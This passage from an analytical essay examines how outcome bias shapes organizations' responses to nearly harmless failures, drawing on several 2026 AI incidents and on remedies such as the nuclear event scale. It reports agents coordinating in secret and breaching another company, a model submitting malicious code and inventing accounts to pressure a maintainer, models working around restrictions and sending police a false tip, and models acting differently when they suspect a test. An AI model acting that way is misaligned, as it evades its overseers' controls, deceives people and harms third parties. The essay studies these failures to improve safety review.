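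No barrier at OpenAI is known to have stopped the attack on Hugging Face. The activity wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on July 12, and Wijk and colleagues don't know why so many ended then. OpenAI's monitoring didn't raise an alert until July 19, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion. The alert led OpenAI to stop the agents that were still active on its own network.

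The agents' narrow aim also limited the damage. They were looking for information about a test and did not appear to be seeking money or trying to destroy anything. Training shapes what agents pursue, so this was not pure luck. But OpenAI had not designed the aim as a safeguard, and agents working for a criminal would have had a different one.

Earlier signs had appeared in late May, when an OpenAI team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage in a shared internal service. The security team repaired the service, which happened to erase the agents' message board, and the tests resumed. Within days, other agents had built a new message board.

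OpenAI says the leaders handling the outage did not know about the message board or what it meant. If so, the problem was more that they never heard about the most important part of the near-miss than that they underrated it, as with the aviation officials who never received the reports of turbulence behind Boeing 757s. Without this explanation, the episode would look like a resilient reading with bad consequences, in which people carried on because the service was running again.

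OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", meaning evidence that highly capable agents can now get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human directed. This is a vulnerable reading, even though OpenAI had the most obvious reason to prefer a resilient one. The statement also supports some resilient points, such as the absence of harm to customers. These are compatible with the warning because they concern what the agents damaged, not what they could do.

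A company can also gain from a vulnerable reading. Calling the attack a warning shot admits a failure, but it also advertises how capable the models are. OpenAI added that many other companies' models, including some that anyone can download, would soon have similar abilities. This may well be true, but it also makes the problem look less specific to OpenAI.

The independent investigation also had limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", to analyze the records. They let OpenAI remove non-public information, but say they noted every important removal. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to AI models. They write that they knew a report like theirs could discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some drafting decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

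Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* what OpenAI had still not disclosed. METR later called for independent investigations into the root causes of such behavior. According to The Decoder, METR said investigators would need to run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents.

OpenAI locked away the research model, delayed some of its most advanced training, tightened the isolation of its agents and put more computing power into monitoring their reasoning. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some training, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). After a research model then gained limited internet access, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. Under the rules since then, described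 in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the most advanced training has no live internet access, a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, and each model needs a review before it moves from research to staff use and then to release.

The September pause does not fit easily with the idea that harmless near-misses simply make people complacent. Unauthorized internet access had not stopped the tests in May, but after limited access in September, OpenAI halted work on its most capable models for eleven days. The two events may have differed in ways that justified different responses, and the leaders may have heard about the second one sooner. But the attack on Hugging Face, which came between them, gave OpenAI reason to raise its estimate of *q* by showing what agents could do once they were online.

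California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI*, 2026). Hindsight bias can distort judgments of foreseeability, so the best evidence dates from before the attack. The team's observations in May would have been just as relevant if the agents had never reached Hugging Face.

### A test that reached a real software project

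Another failure that July occurred in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) that no harm resulted.

Code submitted by a stranger normally reaches nobody else until a project maintainer accepts it, so the maintainer was the main barrier, and the fake accounts were an attempt to weaken it. The barrier works when a maintainer reads such code and rejects it, but if the maintainer is simply too busy to look, only luck prevents harm.

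Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The institute's finding of no harm does not contradict this, because it concerns actual severity and Anthropic was grading conduct. Someone who read only one of these judgments might mistake the event for a minor one or a disaster.

The institute was responsible for a test that ran with internet access on and the model's safeguards against cyberattacks off, so it had reason to emphasize that nobody was hurt. Anthropic had built the model, so it had reason to point out the unusual conditions. Its harsh description of the model's conduct is more credible because it went against that interest, though a company that markets itself as safety-focused may also benefit from looking candid.

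Although the incident ended harmlessly, the institute replayed the scenario, which can show how often the model behaves this way when a single event can't. The model attacked no less often when told that its target was a real, unrelated person, even though it often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. So the attack was not just a misunderstanding about whether the target was real, and being able to judge the act as harmful did not stop the model from doing it.

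Newer Claude models attacked less often in these replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so the artificial setting may partly explain the lower attack rate. Suppose a newer model attacks in 10 of 100 replays and says it is being tested in 60. If all 10 attacks occur in the other 40 replays, the attack rate in those 40 is 25%, compared with 10% overall. Even the 25% figure could be misleading, since a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

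### Unintended actions on real websites

On October 9 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It reported that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, both in tests and in the company's everyday work. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal.

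The best-known case happened in July, when Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, according to Fortune in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Police who ask the public for tips have to expect false ones, so their screening is meant to catch this kind of error, even if nobody designed it with AI in mind. It probably works best on tips that are obviously worthless. A false tip with a plausible name and date might have taken detectives days to investigate or led them to an innocent person.

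The police called the two months that passed before Anthropic detected and reported the tip "unacceptable". The tip had done almost no damage, so their complaint makes more sense as a judgment about what would have happened if the tip had been believable. Nobody at the company could have corrected it during those two months. The delay made little difference because the tip was labeled as spam, just as the skipped confirmation in March made little difference because there happened to be a backup.

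"Minimal" is therefore a fair description of the actual harm, but it is not a measure of how well Anthropic was watching its models. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, so it does not seem to have treated the word as a reason to carry on as before. The suspension is a broad restriction for events with so little impact, and it limits what the company can test. But it applies to evaluations, and some of the reported actions happened in everyday internal use.

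### Why the organizations responded

The three failures at AI developers and the British institute led to pauses, restrictions and published investigations, which contradicts the simple expectation that a harmless result reliably makes people complacent. These responses fit better with the view that the effect depends on how vivid the danger is. People in the hurricane experiments became more cautious when the near-miss came with a vivid reminder of possible harm, and airlines improved after near-misses in which the danger was obvious. The danger was similarly vivid when agents attacked another company or invented people to pressure a stranger.

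The harmless result was one of several influences on what the organizations did, and publicity is the easiest of the others to see. After the false report about the ship, publicity seems to explain the timing of nearly everything that happened in public. Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion when OpenAI discovered its own part in it, so OpenAI had less choice about disclosure than its openness might suggest. But OpenAI began stopping the agents because of an internal alert, before the public knew the agents were OpenAI's. Anthropic reported on the websites after the Hugging Face attack had made agents' misbehavior a public issue, so it may have judged its own incidents more severely than it would have a year earlier.

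California filed its suit more than six weeks after OpenAI's September pause had ended, so the suit can't have caused the pause, though OpenAI's managers may have expected something like it. Fear of a lawsuit gives a company a reason to add safeguards, but also a reason to say as little as possible, since a plaintiff can quote a phrase like "warning shot" against it. OpenAI used the phrase anyway, which suggests that legal caution did not determine everything it did.

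Pauses delay products and cost money, which makes them better evidence of concern than statements are. They can also serve a commercial purpose, such as reassuring customers or preventing a worse incident that would cost more. OpenAI attributed its new safeguards to the attack and, separately, to the capabilities of its next model, Astra. It might therefore have introduced some of the restrictions even if the agents had never left their test.

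Across the four failures, the most visible changes followed the one with confirmed harm to another company. The false report about the ship, which arguably had the worst potential consequences, led to no announced change. Outcome bias would produce this pattern, but so would a military at war keeping its corrections secret. Isolating the effect of a harmless result would require two failures with the same publicity and the same company that differed only in the harm, and no two of these events meet that condition.

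The four events are also a selected group. The public knows of them because journalists, victims or the organizations themselves chose to describe them, and an organization that dismisses a near-miss has no reason to publish a report. The events can show that people sometimes take a nearly harmless failure seriously, but not how often they do.

| | Chinese ship | Hugging Face | UK institute's test | Real websites |
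|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the system did | A chatbot misidentified a ship's cargo | Agents communicated without permission and attacked another company | A model submitted malicious code and used fake accounts to apply pressure | Models worked around restrictions, and one sent police a false tip |
| Harm | A needless military deployment, but no boarding | Intrusion and limited loss of private data | None, according to the institute | Minimal, according to Anthropic |
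| What prevented worse | Officials re-examined the intelligence, either as a routine check or an unplanned catch | Many runs ended for unknown reasons, the agents had a narrow aim, and a late alert stopped activity at OpenAI | Submitted code normally needs a maintainer's approval | For the tip, the spam label |
| Resilient points | The Pentagon affirmed "rigorous verification" without confirming the event | OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or products | The institute reported no harm | Anthropic called the impact minimal |
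| Vulnerable points | A source said it "almost started a war" | OpenAI called it a "warning shot" | Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" | Police called the delay "unacceptable" |
| What followed | Senators asked for investigations, and the Pentagon announced no change | Pauses, tighter isolation, an outside investigation and a lawsuit by California | Replays of the scenario and reports by both bodies | No live internet access in Anthropic's internal evaluations |
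| Other likely influences | Press coverage, party politics and military secrecy | Hugging Face's disclosure, fear of lawsuits and the coming release of Astra | The reputations of both bodies | Public attention to earlier incidents and the involvement of government websites |

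## What reduces the effect of a harmless result

Much of what OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026 followed publicity or an attack that nobody could ignore. Most harmless failures don't attract that attention, so an organization that wants to learn from them needs a routine that works even when nobody is worried. Remedies for outcome bias change what graders know about it, which parts of the case they see, or what they must write down.

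### Warning the graders

The easiest remedy is to tell graders about outcome bias and ask them to ignore the result, but this probably does little. Seven of Baron and Hershey's students thought the result shouldn't affect their ratings, yet still rated successful decisions higher. None of the experiments described so far tested a warning given in advance, which might work somewhat better. But a grader who already knows that nothing was lost can't easily tell how he would have graded the decision without knowing the result, so he doesn't know how far to adjust his grade. A warning could also make him ignore a result that was real evidence of something the file left out.

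### Hiding the result

A grader who doesn't know the result can't be swayed by it. In a peer-review experiment described in EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), Emerson, Warme and colleagues wrote two versions of a clinical trial report, identical except that one had a positive main finding and the other found no difference. The 210 reviewers, from two orthopedic journals, detected more errors in the no-difference version, scored the methods higher in the positive version, and were more likely to recommend publishing the positive version. If they had scored the methods before seeing the finding, they would have had no basis for treating the two versions differently.

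Based on the Dutch physicians' judgments of emergency care, hiding the good result would have cut approvals by about two thirds in the poorly handled chest pain case but changed little in the well-handled abdominal case.

To grade the coding agent this way, a company could give the grader the agent's permissions, the backup log and the agent's record up to the delete command, but leave out what happened next. The grader could still guess the outcome if the company sent only harmful failures for review, so the files should include harmless failures too. Where staff grade alerts as they come in, they can lock the first grade before anyone looks for a backup.

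Permanently hiding the result from the grader would discard evidence. A successful restore might reveal an automatic backup that was missing from the log, which is a sound reason to lower the grade for potential harm. A two-stage procedure keeps that evidence. The grader commits to a grade before learning the result, and may then change the grade only by writing down what the result revealed about the danger, not just that no orders were lost.

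### Comparing two endings

Another approach is to show the grader the same conduct with both endings. When Kneer and Machery did this with the two mothers at the bath, a large majority of participants judged them equally blameworthy, though many still wanted a harsher punishment for the mother whose child had drowned. The comparison therefore works better for grading conduct than for setting penalties.

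Judging two people side by side can make the bias worse. Sezer, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming the outcome bias*, asked people to evaluate someone whose fair intentions had led to a bad result, someone whose selfish intentions had led to a good one, or both together. People who saw both gave the results more weight, although the researchers had expected them to give the results less. People who judged one person at a time also paid more attention to intentions when they rewarded and punished, and showed less outcome bias when they recommended how to divide funds between investment managers.

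The two findings are compatible because they come from different kinds of pairs. The mothers had behaved identically, so a reader could see that they differed only in luck. Sezer's pairs differed in both intentions and results, and results may be easier to compare. A review board that ranks a month's AI incidents in one list is making the second kind of comparison. It will have to rank an agent that asked permission and lost some data against one that skipped the check and lost nothing, and the easiest way to do that is by the size of the loss.

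In the last of their five experiments, Sezer and colleagues drew participants' attention to intentions before revealing the results, which helped those who judged both people together overcome the bias. This supports grading conduct before considering the result. Francesca Gino, one of the paper's four authors, has faced allegations of data fraud in other papers and denies them. On the website Many Co-Authors, the other three say that Sezer and Zhang collected and analyzed all the data for this paper and that only those two had access to the data files.

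### Making the near-harm visible

The hurricane experiments showed that people take more care when an account of a near-miss includes some sign of the harm that almost happened. An incident report can include that sign by stating which barrier failed and what stopped the damage, both of which are missing from a report like "Database deleted, restored from backup."

Organizations can also prompt people to look more closely at near-misses. Dillon, Tinsley and Rogers (2014), in *Using organizational messages to improve the recognition of near-miss events on projects*, ran three studies with MBA students and with NASA managers and contractors. People examined near-misses more critically after receiving subtle messages that promoted a sense of accountability, the significance of the project or aversion to risk. Results from subtle prompts have often failed to replicate in other areas of psychology,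 so it would be unwise to rely on such messages.

In *Organizational Correctives for Improving Recognition of Near-Miss Events*, Dillon, Tinsley, Madsen and Rogers combined laboratory studies with NASA's reports of anomalies on its missions. They found that people were more likely to recognize near-misses when the project was important and when the safety climate was strong, meaning that the organization visibly put safety ahead of competing goals. An important mission might produce more anomaly reports because its engineers recognized more near-misses, but it might also have had more engineers looking or more things going wrong. The laboratory studies complement the reports because they can hold the event constant and change only what participants are told.

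A project's importance can't be enough by itself to reduce the effect of a harmless result. The shuttle was NASA's most prominent program in 1985, and its managers still accepted damage to the O-rings flight after flight. Many people also want an important project to stay on schedule.

### A separate grade for what could have happened

The remedies so far try to improve a grader's judgment. A grading rule can instead require a second grade that doesn't depend on the result. The nuclear industry has long used such a rule in its International Nuclear Event Scale, created in 1990 by experts convened by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN body, and the OECD's nuclear agency. According to the IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009), the vast majority of events are failures of equipment or procedures, many of which have no actual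 consequences. If raters looked only at consequences, they would rate every harmless event zero, and the scale would be "of no real value" in putting those events into perspective.

Raters therefore assess each event by its impact on people and the environment, the damage to barriers that contain radiation, and the loss of "defense in depth", the industry's term for having several safeguards in a row. The highest of the three ratings becomes the event's level, from 1 (anomaly) to 7 (major accident, such as Chernobyl).

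To rate defense in depth at reactors that are shut down and at many other nuclear facilities, the rater first asks how bad an accident could have been if every safeguard had failed, then counts the independent safeguards, or "safety layers", that were still in place.

| Safety layers left | Worst accident would be Level 5–7 | Worst accident would be Level 3–4 | Worst accident would be Level 1–2 |
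|---|---|---|---|
| More than 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 or 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

To count as a layer, a safeguard should generally fail only about once in every 100 times it is needed. Two alarms that work through the same switch count as one layer. A single remaining layer that is exceptionally reliable, such as a reactor's pressure vessel, can lower the rating to zero. The rater may raise the rating by one level, within the limits in the table, if the event revealed a shared cause of failure, poor procedures or a weak safety culture.

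The manual has a separate version of these rules for operating reactors. In one example, a fault disconnected a reactor from the grid. A voltage surge tripped two of four backup power units, so two of the four emergency diesel generators could not supply their circuits. Staff restored the power by hand about 20 minutes later. The reactor had shut down as it should, and the remaining cooling was more than sufficient. The basic rating was therefore Level 1, but the final rating was Level 2 because the same surge could easily have disabled all four units. In another example, a fire cut off all electricity to a plant, and staff kept the reactor cool with diesel fire pumps, which are not a normal safety system. Nobody was harmed, and the event was rated Level 3.

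Level 3 is the highest rating that a loss of defense in depth can receive, so the scale understates the danger of some near-misses. The designers wanted each level to be about ten times as severe as the one below, which makes a Level 7 accident about 10,000 times as severe as a Level 3 event. If only one layer of defense stands between a plant and a Level 7 accident, and that layer fails one time in 100, the expected severity is 100 times that of Level 3, which corresponds to Level 5. The calculation is rough, but it shows how combining harm and danger in one number can hide the danger. The limit makes sense for the scale's main purpose of telling the public how serious an event was. An organization that wants to prevent the next event would do better to publish separate grades for harm and danger side by side.

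The nuclear scale is well established, but its long use doesn't show how much bias it removes, because that use was not an experiment. A grader who knows that no harm resulted might still be generous in deciding whether a doubtful safeguard counts as a layer. But the rule makes that decision explicit, so a second grader can check it.

### Getting people to report

Grading rules don't help with near-misses that nobody reports. ECRI's *What is Near-Miss Reporting?* describes a collection of more than five million patient safety reports. Two thirds concerned events that reached a patient and only 15% were labeled near-misses, although near-misses are 10 to 100 times as common as actual events. If those figures are right, an event that reached a patient was between 40 and 450 times as likely as a near-miss to enter the collection.

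People may keep quiet about a near-miss even when they understand the danger. *Prevent or Report?* (Bakshi and Peura, 2022) presents a mathematical model of a firm that can't see near-misses and relies on the same employee or contractor to prevent and report them. The firm can't observe how careful this person is, so it has to pay enough to make care worthwhile. A report lets the firm find and fix the root cause, after which it depends less on that person's care and can pay less for it.

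In an invented example, a contractor earns an extra $1,000 a month for checking backups by hand. If he reports the March deletion, the company will automate the backups and stop the payments, so a $200 reward won't persuade him to report it.

Bakshi and Peura also found that a firm may choose not to record near-misses, even when its employees are willing to report them, and may strengthen the incentives for precaution instead. The two aims conflict because a bonus for every month without a near-miss rewards both care and silence. Whether employees stay silent or the firm chooses not to record near-misses, the firm loses a chance to make the process safer. A reporting rule is therefore likely to help when the person who reports doesn't lose money by the repair, and to achieve little otherwise. The model includes no data on how often either happens, but it shows a reason for silence that training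 about bias would not remove.

Existing reporting systems mostly try to remove the fear of punishment. *Reporting and preventing medical mishaps* examined 12 near-miss reporting systems outside medicine. Ten were confidential and two anonymous, and most gave feedback to the people in their field. Some offered legal immunity for prompt reports, which in American aviation means within ten days. These protections wouldn't help the contractor, who fears losing income rather than being blamed.

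### Recording AI near-misses

The tests described here used medical cases, research papers, storms and space missions, so applying their results to AI failures extends them beyond what was tested. The table distinguishes between methods taken from those fields and methods people already use on AI failures, though the fact that people use a method does not show that it reduces the bias.

| Remedy | Evidence | Position for AI failures |
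|---|---|---|
| Warning graders | Indirect, from students who rejected the result but used it | Borrowed |
| Hiding the result | Experiments in peer review and medicine | Borrowed |
| Comparing matched endings | Experiments with stories about negligence | Borrowed, though the UK institute's replays also look beyond a single ending |
| Making near-harm visible | Experiments on hurricanes and space projects | Borrowed |
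| Grading potential severity separately | Practice in nuclear power and some hospitals | Borrowed, though METR already grades conduct without counting damage |
| Protected near-miss reporting | Practice in aviation and elsewhere, and a theoretical model | Proposed, while public databases already accept some near-misses |

Apolitical's *Learning before harm*, a 2026 opinion article, proposes that public bodies record AI near-misses in the risk registers and incident reviews they already have. It starts with an English High Court case that July, in which formal submissions on behalf of the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) had cited two legal authorities that did not exist. The CPS said generative AI may have been the immediate source, but that the cause that mattered was inadequate checking. Nobody noticed the false citations until they had passed from one document to another and through an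 early stage of the case. They did not affect the outcome.

The CPS apologized, reviewed 78 other cases the same lawyer had handled and shared the lesson internally. The article calls this proportionate, but points out that checking one lawyer's cases shows only whether that lawyer repeated the error. Others may be using the same workflow, and the next false citation may get through if the only safeguard is an attentive reader. The article therefore recommends a review that identifies both the safeguard that failed and the one that caught the error, and checks that staff feel free to report such problems.

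A review of this kind needs the original AI output. Axon's Draft One writes draft police reports from body camera audio, and police agencies can choose to keep the first draft. If they don't, an officer who corrects an invented detail in the draft also erases the evidence of the error.

The Federation of American Scientists wants Congress to set up a national system. It considers the incident collections of the Responsible AI Collaborative and the OECD better suited to public accountability than to government use because their scope and reliability are limited. A proposal in Independent Australia would create an Australian register of near-misses, including cases in which "a person, safeguard or accident" prevented the full harm. Because that definition is so loose, the register would need to record what prevented the harm in each case, or its totals would be hard to interpret. Wei and Heim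 treat mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels as separate design choices. An AI scheme could use both, with a legal duty to report the most serious events and a protected voluntary channel for the rest.

Counting safety layers, as the nuclear industry does, requires care when applied to AI. If an engineer approves an agent's commands by reading the agent's own summary, and a monitoring model reads the same summary, one misleading summary can fool both, so the two checks should count as one layer. The radioactive material involved also physically limits how bad a nuclear accident can be, while a general-purpose AI model has no such limit. The nearest substitute is the limit set by what a particular agent can access, such as a single database.

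### When caution goes too far

Recording every near-miss would make the important ones hard to find. According to Claims Journal, studies show that crews make at least one potentially hazardous error on 68% of commercial flights. An airline with 1,000 flights a day would have to write up about 680 of them. The Australian proposal would leave out minor model errors for this reason. A company could also investigate only failures that left one remaining barrier or none.

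ISHN's *How to improve your near miss reporting* says most workplace reporting systems collect two kinds of report: events too severe or too public to hide, and harmless oddities such as paper cuts or a deer beside the road. The serious near-misses in between go unreported because the system in effect punishes the people who report them. The High Court case suggests which conduct to punish. Apolitical's article distinguishes an honest error that someone discloses promptly from recklessness, concealment or deliberate fabrication. Without that distinction, staff learn to hide mistakes. But as Bakshi and Peura describe, an organization that promised never to punish anyone would remove one reason for staff to be careful.

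Grades for potential harm also tend to rise over time, because graders don't want to have rated a near-miss as minor if a disaster follows. Suppose five of a year's 100 near-misses are serious, and a team can investigate ten. If graders put ten in the top class, including those five, the team will investigate all five serious ones. If they put 60 in the top class, again including the five, and the team picks ten of the 60 at random, it will on average investigate fewer than one of the five.

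Speculation about worst cases, such as a war over the Chinese ship, is harder to control. An organization can require graders to list each further failure that a worst case depends on, much as the nuclear raters consider which other safeguards would have had to fail. Vivid wording may correct people who underestimate a danger, but it is unhelpful for those who already overestimate it, such as the tornado survivors who put their risk of injury at ten times the experts' figure.

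### What the grader would write

Under a combined procedure, one grader fills in the first four rows below without knowing the result of the deletion. Someone else then reveals the result, and the grader fills in the remaining rows.

| Entry | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | The agent misread an instruction to delete test data and deleted the live database | The same |
| Conduct | It skipped the required confirmation and hid nothing | The same |
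| Barriers left | None that is dependable, since the log shows a fresh backup only one day in ten | The same |
| Potential severity | Major: the log shows gaps of up to three weeks between backups | The same |
| Actual severity | Minor: an hour of orders, which staff re-entered | Major: three weeks of orders |
| What limited the harm | A backup that an employee happened to start that morning | Nothing |
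| Changes to the first grades | None, because the log already gave the odds of a fresh backup | None |
| Action | Remove the agent's permission to delete live data, automate backups and test a restore | The same, plus compensation and a review of why the March report had no effect |

The backup saved the company in March, but it doesn't count as a barrier because a safeguard that is missing nine days in ten falls far short of the nuclear standard. If the company had made automatic hourly backups and tested them regularly, the grader would have counted one layer and set the potential severity at about an hour of lost orders.

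Two graders could still disagree about the worst case. They can justify a loss of three weeks of orders from the log, since gaps that long had occurred before. A grader who wanted to write "catastrophic" because the shop might have gone bankrupt would need to show from its accounts that losing three weeks of orders could bankrupt it.
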